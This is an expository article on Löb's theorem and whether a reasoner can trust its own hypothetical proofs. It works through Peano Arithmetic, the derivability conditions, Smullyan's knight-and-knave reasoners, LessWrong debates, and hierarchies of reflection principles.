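# Whether a reasoner can trust its own hypothetical proofs

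## The question and the terms it needs

In logic and epistemology, the problem of self-trust is whether a reasoner can rely on its own methods of proof as a whole, and not just on the particular proofs it has examined. Someone who works through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes believes the conclusion because of the steps, and anyone who doubts it can recheck them. To trust its methods as a whole, a reasoner must believe in advance, for every statement, that if it were to prove the statement, the statement would be true. It can't support this belief by checking the steps of each proof, because most of the proofs do not exist. They are hypothetical proofs, which the reasoner only supposes it might find.

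In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem implying that a consistent formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs cannot prove that all its proofs can be trusted. Trust in hypothetical proofs nevertheless looks like a harmless generalisation of trust in actual ones, since a person who accepts each proof on reading it seems already committed to accepting them all. The theorem's implications for reasoners who are not formal systems are disputed. The dispute is hard to follow without a few terms from logic, because much of the confusion comes from treating two of them as the same.

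### Formal systems, soundness and consistency

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules. An axiom is a statement used as a starting point. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The last statement in the list is a theorem. The rules have to be mechanical, so that someone who understood nothing about the subject could still check that each statement follows.

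Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a symbol for zero and a symbol S for "the next number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). They are enough to prove that 2 + 1 = 3:

- SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0), by the axiom for x + Sy
- SS0 + 0 = SS0, by the axiom for x + 0
- SS0 + S0 = SSS0, putting the two lines together

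Further axioms define multiplication and state that zero is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Most of PA's strength comes from induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n has it, then every number has it. For example, PA needs induction to prove that 0 + x = x for every x. The addition axioms include x + 0 = x but not 0 + x = x, and calculating with particular numbers can't prove the second statement for all numbers. Induction proves it in two steps. First, 0 + 0 = 0. Second, if 0 + n = n, then 0 + Sn = S(0 + n) = Sn.

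A statement P is provable in PA if some proof in PA ends with P. Logicians write this as □P, and when they discuss more than one system, they have to say which one the box refers to.

A system can prove false statements. It is sound if all its theorems are true, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may be unsound. For example, consider a system that has PA's axioms for addition and the extra axiom 12 = 0, but lacks induction and the axiom that zero comes after no number. This system proves that 7 + 8 = 3, which is false of the natural numbers, so it is unsound. It is still consistent, because the hours on a clock face satisfy all its axioms. Adding 2 + 2 = 5 to the whole of PA, however, makes it inconsistent, because PA already proves that 2 +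 2 is not 5. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1, so logicians usually express the consistency of PA as the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, or ¬□(0 = 1).

PA is sound as far as anyone knows, but it does not prove every true statement. According to the first theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

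Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic, so PA has no sentence that means "everything provable in PA is true". Logicians instead use the soundness schema, the collection of all statements of the form □P → P, one for each P. These statements don't need the word "true" because they use P itself in place of "P is true".

### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

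Statements of PA are about numbers, and Kurt Gödel found a way to make them about proofs too, by giving every formula and every proof a number. There are many ways to do this. The essential requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, is that the coding be a purely mechanical routine. A simple version gives the symbol "0" the number 1 and the symbol "=" the number 2. It codes a string of symbols by raising the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on to the numbers of the symbols in order, and multiplying the results. The formula "0 = 0" then has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since every number breaks into primes in only one way, anyone given 90 can recover the formula.

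A proof is a list of formulas, so the same trick turns a whole proof into a single number. Whether a list proves a given formula then depends on how two numbers are related, which we can check by calculation. □P is the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of P. It is the same kind of statement as "there exists an even prime", and PA may or may not prove it. *Gödel's Proof*, a set of teaching notes at Earlham College, remarks on how unlikely it seems that natural numbers could represent proofs in this way.

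Such a formula does express provability in PA, in the sense that it is true of exactly those statements that PA proves, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explained to a doubtful reader in the 2025 blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*. If a proof of P exists, PA can verify it by calculation, and so PA proves □P. But if no proof exists, there may be no finite calculation that shows this, because a search through all possible proofs never ends.

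Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence whose posts started much of the recent discussion, wrote in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) that mathematical logic taught him to distinguish five things. For 2 + 1 = 3, these are the statement itself, its truth, its quotation (the string of symbols, or its code number), a proof of the statement, and a proof that the quoted string is provable. The three-line derivation above proves the statement. A proof of □(2 + 1 = 3) would be much longer, and its conclusion would be about code numbers.

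### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

Logicians apply all this to reasoners by replacing "P is provable" with "the reasoner believes P". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, takes the idea from Raymond Smullyan, who found "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and systems that prove them. The parallel holds only if the reasoner believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it holds those beliefs, and can entertain sentences that refer to themselves. Most people can reason about self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach points out, but nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so the parallel fits an idealised reasoner better than a real person.

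Suppose a reasoner's mathematics is exactly PA. When it has a proof, such as the three-line proof of 2 + 1 = 3, it accepts the conclusion. That belief is not about PA, proofs or the reasoner.

Trusting a fixed system other than one's own is a different attitude. Imagine a mathematician who learns from a reliable colleague that PA proves some statement. She has never seen the proof, but she thinks PA is sound, and so she believes the statement. Her belief has the form □P → P, where the box means "provable in PA", and she holds it from outside: her own reasoning includes an opinion about PA that PA itself does not supply. (Logicians make this attitude formal in a system called PA+1, which is PA together with the soundness schema for PA.)

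A reasoner's trust in every proof it might itself produce also has the form □P → P, but here the box refers to the reasoner's own system, including this trust itself. Some instances are trivial. If PA proves P, then it also proves □P → P, because a conditional follows once its second half is established. So PA proves "if 2 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 2 + 1 = 3". The problematic instances are those where the reasoner has not proved P, especially those where it has refuted P. For example, "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" amounts to a guarantee that no proof of 2 + 2 = 5 exists, because 2 + 2 is not 5. Löb's theorem implies that PA, if consistent, proves □P → P only when it proves P.

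This kind of self-trust may appeal partly because people confuse proof with knowledge. The usual logics of knowledge have an axiom that if someone knows P, then P is true. This seems a truism because people do not count a false belief as knowledge. Ahrenbach observes that under Smullyan's parallel, the axiom becomes the claim that whatever the system proves is true, which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove about itself. That claim is not a truism, because the meaning of "proved by me" does not include truth.

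The belief that one is consistent is weaker than the belief that one is sound. For the PA reasoner, it is the single statement ¬□(0 = 1), which follows from one instance of the soundness schema, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, together with the fact that 0 is not 1. A reasoner could correctly believe that it is consistent and still be wrong about much else, as the clock system is wrong about 7 + 8. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove even its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

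It is less clear what this implies about people. Schwarz argued that if a machine could in principle list a person's mathematical beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with PA, then the person cannot consistently believe that those beliefs are consistent. In April 2026 a commenter on his post found a gap. The argument concerns an arithmetical sentence that encodes the consistency of the person's beliefs, but one can believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" in the ordinary sense without believing that sentence. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could surely do so. The argument therefore needs a further step to connect the coded sentence to the ordinary belief. Schwarz conceded the gap, though he still suspects that there is a real paradox nearby.

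### The calculators, and where the debate arose

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (8 August 2008) uses two calculators to give a simpler picture of the difference between answering a question and trusting one's own answers. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first calculator computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" and displays 5. The second computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when you press '2', '+' and '3'?" It can display 5, 54 or anything else and be correct, because the question is about its own output.

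On 19 August Yudkowsky added another calculator, which works out what the ordinary one will display, by tracing its transistors if necessary. This calculator also gives 5. So a calculator can reason about another calculator without a problem, provided the other one is answering a question about numbers. He matched the ordinary calculator with PA, the one that studies it with PA+1, and the one that reports on itself with a system that asserts its own soundness.

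The comparison helps tell these apart, but it is misleading on one point. The self-reporting calculator could give any answer, but it gives only one and never contradicts itself, whereas a system that contains PA and asserts its own soundness proves every statement, including both 2 + 3 = 5 and its negation. The comparison also has no calculator that corresponds to the weaker belief that one is consistent.

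Yudkowsky was writing about ethics at the time, and wanted to show that a person who wonders what is right is asking a fixed question, not "What will I decide?", which any decision would answer correctly. He posted the *Cartoon Guide*, which he drew with Marcello Herreshoff, on 17 August 2008. On 19 August he used Löb's theorem to argue that one should believe a conclusion because it follows from specific trustworthy rules, never because one happens to have reached it. He applied this argument to morality in another post on 20 August. All three posts are now on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

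The *Cartoon Guide* opens by summing up Löb's theorem as showing that "a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". One reader objected that truth means nothing to a formal system beyond the rules for manipulating symbols. The soundness schema avoids this objection because it never mentions truth. On 28 March 2023, a LessWrong user asked why anyone would make the claim, since Löb's theorem does not state it explicitly. Several people replied with short derivations, and one asked whether a proof that some atrocity is a duty would make it a duty. The user was not persuaded, and defended self-trust by saying that if one can write a proof of P, then one has proved P. That is correct, but it shows only that what is provable is provable (□P → □P), whereas self-trust needs □P → P.

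The mathematical evidence on whether a reasoner can have that trust comes from Löb's theorem and from the stronger systems that logicians build to justify trusting weaker ones. The rest of the evidence comes from thought experiments, philosophical arguments about what using a method commits someone to, the record of errors in real proofs, and attempts to design artificial reasoners that can rely on themselves or their successors.

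## What Löb's theorem proves about a system that trusts itself

Löb's theorem grew out of a question about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Gödel had constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "G is not provable in PA", and had shown that PA cannot prove G if PA is consistent. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin considered the opposite case, a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to "H is provable in PA", and asked whether PA proves H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls this question deceptively simple. If PA proves H, then H is true, and if PA does not prove H, then H is false. Neither outcome looks contradictory, so it is hard to see which one holds.

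Löb showed in 1955 that PA does prove H. His argument needs only half of the equivalence, □H → H, and it works for any other statement in place of H. The general result is Löb's theorem:

**If PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C.**

Here C is any statement of arithmetic, and □ means "provable in PA". The conditional □C → C, an instance of the soundness schema, means that if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it also proves C.

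### The proof, line by line

The proof relies on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays formulated them in a 1939 textbook and Löb later streamlined them, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. They have no standard names, but short labels make the proof easier to follow:

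- **Checking:** if PA proves A, then PA proves □A. PA does this by checking the proof's code number.
- **Combining:** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one can write them one after the other and add B as the last line.
- **Internal checking:** PA proves □A → □□A. This is the argument for checking, formalised inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

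None of these is the claim A → □A, that if a statement is true then it is provable, which PA does not prove in general. Checking applies only after PA has proved A, and internal checking assumes that A is provable, which is stronger than assuming that A is true.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma supplies. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, PA proves some sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code has the property. To find this sentence, let B(x) be the formula "the sentence you get by putting the number x into the formula with code x has the property", and let b be the code of B(x). Putting b into B(x) gives the sentence B(b), which amounts to "the sentence you get by putting b into the formula with code b has the property". The formula with code b is B(x), so the sentence described is B(b) itself.

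Suppose PA proves □C → C. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then C". PA then proves every line below.

1. L ↔ (□L → C). The diagonal lemma provides this.
2. L → (□L → C). This is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → C)). PA has proved line 2, so by checking it also proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □L → □(□L → C). By combining, a proof of L could be joined to the proof of line 2 to give a proof of □L → C.
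5. □L → (□□L → □C). By combining again, a proof of □L would then give a proof of C.
6. □L → □□L. By internal checking, if there is a proof of L, there is also a proof of □L.
7. □L → □C. This follows from lines 5 and 6: a proof of L is all it takes to get a proof of C.
8. □C → C. This is what we supposed PA proves.
9. □L → C. This follows from lines 7 and 8.
10. L. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows.
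11. □L. PA has now proved L, so by checking it proves that L is provable.
12. C. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

The proof first uses the supposition about C at line 8. PA proves the first seven lines for every C, including false ones, and this doesn't lead it to prove anything false.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, a trick for proving anything, which the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses it to prove that there is a Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, there is a Santa Claus." Suppose S is true. Then what S states holds, and since S is true, there is a Santa Claus. This shows that if S is true, there is a Santa Claus. That is what S states, so S is true, and therefore there is a Santa Claus.

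The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), found that the two arguments have the same structure, with "provable" in Löb's where Curry's has "true". Curry's argument uses the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it states. If that principle held for every sentence, the argument would prove everything. PA has no such principle for provability, so Löb's version can't continue past line 7 without the added assumption □C → C. A system that adopts the whole soundness schema has this assumption for every C, and so recreates Curry's paradox inside arithmetic.

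Priest thinks an axiom system for arithmetic should prove every instance of the schema, even if that means giving up a standard rule of logic, because "prove" means something like "establish". But "establish" already implies truth, whereas □C means only that a certain number exists. He seems to rely on the everyday meaning of "prove" to support a claim about formal provability.

### What PA can and cannot guarantee

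If C is 2 + 2 = 4, then PA proves C, so it also proves □C → C. This guarantee holds but is worthless, since PA proves "if 7 is even, then 2 + 2 = 4" for the same reason.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when C is 0 = 1. PA proves that 0 is not 1, so in PA the guarantee □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, it would prove the guarantee, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

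Gödel announced the second incompleteness theorem in 1931, long before Löb's theorem, and used a different argument. He had shown that if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, a sentence equivalent in PA to ¬□G. PA can carry out that argument itself, so PA proves ¬□(0 = 1) → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□(0 = 1), it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

The logician Raymond Smullyan argues in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* that the theorem gives no reason to doubt arithmetic, though it is sometimes taken as one. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reassurance. Smullyan compares relying on such a proof to trusting a man because he says he always tells the truth. He adds that mathematicians can prove that arithmetic is consistent, though only by methods that go beyond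 PA.

A guarantee about future proofs would be useful when C is an open conjecture, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a mathematician wants PA to prove, before anyone has found a proof of the conjecture, that the conjecture is true if PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this guarantee only if the conjecture is itself provable in PA. The mathematician therefore can't get the guarantee if PA refutes the conjecture or leaves it undecided, which are the cases where it would be of use.

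Someone reasoning outside PA can still trust a hypothetical PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture, and needs to believe only that PA is consistent. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA can refute the conjecture by verifying that counterexample through calculation. If PA also proved the conjecture, PA would be inconsistent. This reasoning does not work for the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, because no single calculation could refute it.

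PA does much better with particular proofs. For every number n and every statement C, PA proves "if n codes a proof of C, then C". If n does code a proof of C, then PA proves C, and the conditional follows. If n does not, PA can prove that by calculation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. For example, PA can prove of each number that it does not code a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove the single statement that no number codes such a proof.

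A commenter on *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* suggested that a self-modifying program should rely on "this is a proof of C" instead of "there is a proof of C", which earlier proposals had used. Löb's theorem does not rule out the first kind of trust, because that trust concerns proofs that one can inspect. PA cannot generalize from every particular proof to proofs in general, as trust in hypothetical proofs requires.

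### Why adding the guarantee as an axiom does not help

PA cannot prove that it is sound, so PA+1 adds that claim to PA as new axioms. The box in these axioms still means "provable in PA", so PA+1 trusts PA but not itself. For a system to trust itself, the box has to mean "provable in the enlarged system", with the new axioms included.

This sounds circular, because the axioms would have to mention the system they define. The diagonal lemma avoids this problem. A formula can describe a set of axioms by picking out their code numbers. If x is the code of such a formula, we can describe a larger set: "the axioms of PA, together with every statement of the form 'if C is provable from the axioms that formula x describes, then C'". A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula that is equivalent to this description with its own code in place of x. That formula describes a definite list of axioms,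 which a machine could print, and the resulting system is Self-PA.

Self-PA proves everything. Löb's theorem applies to it because it contains PA, its proofs are just as easy to check, and its own box, which means "provable in Self-PA", satisfies the same three conditions. Self-PA has □C → C as an axiom for every C, so by the theorem it proves every C. Just one of the new axioms, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, is enough, because the twelve lines derive 0 = 1 from it, and everything else follows from 0 = 1.

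A system is inconsistent if it proves even the weaker claim that it is consistent. Aatu Koskensilta gave a short example in the 2023 LessWrong thread. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A that PA proves equivalent to "PA + A is consistent", where PA + A is PA with A as an extra axiom. A might look like an arbitrary claim about whole-number solutions to equations. PA + A proves A, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

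This is not a paradox. PA + A is inconsistent, so PA by itself refutes A. This refutation is correct, because A is equivalent to a claim that turned out to be false.

Koskensilta used the example to argue against a common explanation of the second theorem, that systems such as PA lack some capacity for self-reflection or some mathematical insight. If that were the problem, adding the missing insight as an axiom would fix it. But a consistent system of this sort can't contain the claim of its own consistency, even as an unsupported assertion. Stronger axioms don't change this as long as the three conditions and the diagonal lemma still apply.

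### The proof that 2 = 1

The *Cartoon Guide* ends with a puzzle in which Löb's theorem seems to prove far too much. The puzzle uses the deduction theorem, a standard result about formal proofs. If PA together with an extra assumption H proves F, then PA alone proves H → F. Yudkowsky's argument goes as follows:

- By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C.
- So by the deduction theorem, (□C → C) → C, for every C.
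- In ordinary logic, (X → Y) → Y implies that if X is false, then Y is true. This is because a false X makes X → Y true.
- So if C is not provable, then C is true.
- 2 = 1 is not provable. Therefore 2 = 1.

The mistake is in the move from the first line to the second. Löb's theorem applies when PA proves □C → C, but the deduction theorem requires a proof of C from □C → C as an assumption, and there isn't one. If we rerun the twelve lines with □C → C assumed at line 8, the argument fails at line 11. Lines 9 and 10 follow from the assumption, and line 10 is L. Line 11 then uses checking to get □L, but checking applies only to what PA has proved, and PA has proved only that L follows from the assumption.

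Readers of the *Cartoon Guide* reached the same diagnosis in the comments. The guide's version of the proof has ten steps and a slightly different self-referential sentence, so the failure comes at step 8, which goes from □L → C to □(□L → C). Yudkowsky confirmed that he had this step in mind. Larry D'Anna, one of the readers who found it, explained that "if I can prove X, then I can prove that I can prove X" is a fact about proofs, not a rule for drawing conclusions from assumptions.

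Another reader wondered whether the box could mean "provable from PA plus the assumption". That would repair line 11 but break line 9. Line 7 would then concern provability in the larger system, while the assumption at line 8 would still concern provability in PA, so line 9 would no longer follow from them.

Several commenters instead blamed the last line, because PA cannot prove that 2 = 1 is unprovable without proving its own consistency. They are correct about this, but the argument goes wrong before that line. If PA proved "if 2 = 1 is not provable, then 2 = 1", then, since it also proves that 2 is not 1, it would prove that 2 = 1 is provable. PA would then prove its own inconsistency, which no sound system does.

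The difference between assuming a guarantee and proving it matters beyond the puzzle. If we add the assumption □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 to PA, where the box means "provable in PA", we get PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. As far as anyone knows, that system is also consistent, so we can assume that PA is trustworthy and reason from there without contradiction. A contradiction follows only if the box also covers proofs that use the new assumption.

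### What the theorem does not show

If PA is sound, every instance of the schema □C → C is true, as Priest points out, but PA fails to prove most of them. A false instance would require C to be provable in PA and false, which would make PA unsound. Löb's theorem does not show that PA is unsound or that any instance is false.

The user who started the 2023 thread rejected the *Cartoon Guide*'s summary partly because they miscopied the theorem. PA can prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself, □(□C → C) → □C. The user wrote □C → C instead of the final □C, and so concluded that substituting a false statement for C gives the harmless-sounding "if PA proves that it is consistent, then it is consistent". The correct result is "if PA proves that it is consistent, then it proves a falsehood".

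A system that trusts itself proves both a statement and its negation. The soundness schema has an instance for every statement, including negations, and Löb's theorem applies to each instance separately. The system therefore proves "2 + 2 = 5" from one instance and "2 + 2 is not 5" from another. This contradicts the user's argument that the system need not prove both, since that would require everything to be provable already.

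Another objection in the thread was that if systems like PA can't be trusted to trust themselves, nobody should trust Löb's theorem, which is proved in such a system. This confuses trusting one proof with trusting all possible proofs. A reader can check the proof's twelve lines and accept the conclusion because each line follows, without having to judge any other proof the system might produce.

Another LessWrong post, *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness*, originally had "consistency" in place of "soundness". When the commenter Oscar Cunningham pointed out the difference, the writer tried to prove that the two are equivalent. The writer argued that an unsound system proves some false p, and that because not-p is true, the system also proves not-p and is therefore inconsistent. The mistake, as in the 2 = 1 puzzle, is to assume that the system proves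 not-p because not-p is true.

Cunningham's counterexample was PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". If this system contained a contradiction, PA could prove its own consistency by assuming that it is inconsistent and deriving the contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out, provided PA is consistent. So the system is consistent, although its extra axiom is false. The system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but for each particular number, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof.

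In a later chapter of *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan illustrates this kind of failure with a cheque marked "payable at some bank", in a world with infinitely many banks. Every bank refuses the cheque, but after any finite number of refusals, its writer can still say that other banks remain. Similarly, no finite calculation finds a contradiction in the system, even though the statements it proves cannot all be true.

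### From formal systems to reasoners

Smullyan's parallel between proving and believing carries the theorem over to reasoners. He set it out in *Logicians who reason about themselves*, a 1986 conference paper, and developed it at length in *Forever Undecided*. There Bp, "the reasoner believes p, or will believe it at some time", takes the place of □p. The proofs carry over to what he calls a reasoner of type 4, who meets these conditions:

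- The reasoner believes every logical truth of the simple "and", "or", "if" kind, and whenever it believes p and p → q, it believes q.
- It believes that it reasons in this way. For any p and q, it believes "if I believe p and believe p → q, then I will believe q".
- If it believes p, it believes that it believes p.
- It believes that this is so. For any p, it believes "if I believe p, then I will believe that I believe p".

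The last three conditions match combining, checking and internal checking. Smullyan shows that a type 4 reasoner knows that it is of type 4, so defining a type 5 reasoner as one that knows it is of type 4 would add nothing.

The last thing the proof needs is a self-referential sentence. Smullyan provides one by placing his reasoners on an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. When a native makes a statement to a reasoner who believes these rules, the reasoner will believe that the native is a knight if and only if the statement is true. A native can therefore replace the diagonal lemma by saying something about what the reasoner will believe of him.

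In Smullyan's version of Löb's theorem, a reasoner visits the island hoping that its mineral baths will cure his rheumatism. His doctor has told him that the cure will work if he believes it will. The reasoner trusts the doctor but has no other evidence, and worries that he may never believe in the cure. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

The reasoner thinks, "Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will believe that the cure will work. My doctor says that if I believe this, it will. So if I ever believe he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he said, so he is a knight. Now I believe he is a knight, so the cure will work."

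He now believes in the cure, and if the doctor was right, it will work. The doctor's advice was an instance of Bp → p, and the reasoner had a good reason to accept it, because the belief would help make itself true. Few beliefs do this, but a reasoner that Smullyan calls conceited accepts Bp → p for every p, so it thinks it can never believe anything false. For any p, however absurd, a native could say "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then p", and a conceited type 4 reasoner who accepted the rules of the island would come to believe p.

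Conceit can cause trouble for much less sophisticated reasoners too. Suppose a native says, "You will never believe that I'm a knight", to a conceited reasoner who meets only the first condition. The reasoner argues that if the native were a knave, the statement would be false, so the reasoner would come to believe that the native is a knight. Because the reasoner assumes he is never wrong, he infers that the native would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. He therefore concludes that the native is a knight. This belief makes the native's statement false, so the native is a knave. A reasoner who didn't assume he was never wrong would not have drawn that conclusion.

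If a type 4 reasoner hears the same statement and accepts the rules of the island, believing that it will always be consistent is enough to make it inconsistent. This is Gödel's second theorem in another form.

All of this depends on what the reasoner believes about the native. Smullyan points out that the reasoner can avoid it by refusing to believe the rules of the island. A system such as PA has no such option, because the diagonal lemma makes the self-referential equivalence a theorem. To model this, Smullyan invents Löb's Island, where for every proposition p some native tells the visitor, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then p is true." A type 4 reasoner who visits Löb's Island and believes its rules cannot consistently believe in its own consistency. Without self-referential sentences, the type 4 conditions are compatible with complete self-trust, since the modal logic S4 combines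 them with □p → p and is consistent.

Real people fall short of type 4, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But the argument about the cure takes only a few steps, and a person who accepts each one will reach the same conclusion as Smullyan's idealised reasoner. A person can, however, reject a step that holds for PA. "If I believe he is a knight, I will believe everything that follows" is a prediction about one's own future thinking, and someone who knows they are forgetful or easily distracted has good reason to doubt it.

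A reasoner can also rely on its conclusions without believing that they are always right. Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if, whenever it believes that it believes p (or will), it does believe p. A reasoner can be stable without believing that it is. If PA is sound, it has the corresponding property, because whenever it proves □C, C is provable in PA. Adding a rule that lets PA infer C once it has proved □C would therefore give it no new theorems. But if we added □C → C as an axiom for every C, with the box covering the new axioms as well, the resulting system would prove everything.

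A stable reasoner of type 4 who visits Löb's Island, believes the island's rules and remains consistent can never settle whether it is consistent. It can't believe that it is consistent, because that would make it inconsistent. It also can't believe that it is inconsistent, because it would then believe that it believes a contradiction and, being stable, would believe the contradiction itself.

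## Systems that assert soundness and stay consistent

A system stronger than PA can consistently assert that PA is sound. The simplest example is PA+1, which adds the soundness schema for PA to PA's axioms. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, because the schema includes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, where □ means "provable in PA".

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can. PA+1 therefore has theorems that PA lacks, even though anyone who uses PA already accepts each theorem on proving it. These extra theorems come from reasoning about hypothetical proofs. An axiom □C → C adds something only when there is no proof of C at hand, as with □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

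If PA is sound, all the new axioms are true, so PA+1 is sound too, but PA+1 does not prove its own soundness. Its proofs can use the new axioms, while the box in those axioms refers only to proofs in PA. If □₁ means "provable in PA+1", Löb's theorem holds for PA+1 and □₁, so PA+1 proves □₁C → C only when it proves C. In Self-PA, the box also covers proofs that use the system's own new axioms, and Self-PA proves everything.

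### Three principles of increasing strength

Logicians add several different principles to PA to express trust in it. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

- **Consistency:** the single statement ¬□(0 = 1).
- **The soundness schema**, also known as local reflection: □C → C, one axiom for each statement C.
- **Uniform reflection:** for each formula φ(x), the axiom "for every number x, if PA proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

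The soundness schema is stronger than consistency because a consistent system can prove falsehoods. PA's consistency alone doesn't rule out that PA proves the false statement "PA is inconsistent". PA+1 rules this out because it proves that PA is consistent and has the axiom "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent".

PA plus the single axiom ¬□(0 = 1) cannot rule out that PA proves its own inconsistency. Adding a statement to PA produces a contradiction exactly when PA proves the statement's negation. So PA does not prove its own inconsistency exactly when PA plus ¬□(0 = 1) is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA plus ¬□(0 = 1) cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

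Goodstein sequences show what uniform reflection adds. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is then written in powers of 3, every 3 is replaced with 4, 1 is subtracted, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for an enormous number of steps, but it eventually reaches 0 too.

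Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA can prove this for each starting number separately, and can also prove that such a proof exists for every starting number, but it cannot prove the general statement. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) lists this among several cases where PA proves "for every x, PA proves φ(x)" but not "for every x, φ(x)". Uniform reflection allows the inference from the first to the second, so PA with uniform reflection proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

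PA+1 cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. A statement is Goldbach-type if, like Goldbach's conjecture, it claims that every number passes some mechanical test. PA+1 adds to PA the axioms □C → C. If PA proves C, then PA already proves □C → C. If PA does not prove C, then □C → C follows from the true Goldbach-type statement that no number codes a PA proof of C. So every theorem of PA+1 follows from PA and some true Goldbach-type statements. Goodstein's theorem does not follow from PA and such statements, however many we add.

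### Repeating the step past every finite stage

PA+1 does not prove its own soundness schema, but adding that schema to PA+1 as axioms gives a new system, PA+2. Adding the soundness schema for PA+2 gives PA+3, and so on. Each system proves that the one before it is consistent, but none proves its own consistency.

Combining all these axioms gives PA+ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. (Ordinals extend counting past 0, 1, 2 and so on.) Any proof in PA+ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in PA+n for some finite n. For each n, PA+ω proves that PA+n is consistent, but it does not prove that PA+ω itself is consistent. Adding the soundness schema for PA+ω gives PA+(ω+1), and the sequence continues from there.

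The infinite stages raise a new problem. To state that a system is sound, we need a formula that describes its axioms, and two formulas can describe the same axioms even though PA cannot prove that they do.

For example, suppose a machine prints the axioms of PA one at a time, and after each one checks whether another even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, it also prints 0 = 1. Let U be the system whose axioms are whatever the machine prints. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, U has exactly the axioms of PA.

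PA plus the axiom that U is consistent can prove Goldbach's conjecture very quickly, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom of U, and U would then be inconsistent. Trust in PA alone does not justify the new axiom, though it may seem to, because it is a reason to believe that U is consistent only if U is PA. Nobody can know that U is PA without knowing that the conjecture is true.

Alan Turing, who introduced these sequences in 1939, used a trick of this kind to show that for every true Goldbach-type statement, the stages can be named so that stage ω+1 proves it. In the usual system of names, each finite stage has only one name, so the trick isn't possible before stage ω. No single choice of names works for all of these statements. If one did, it would give a consistent system with a mechanical list of axioms that proved all of them, which is impossible.

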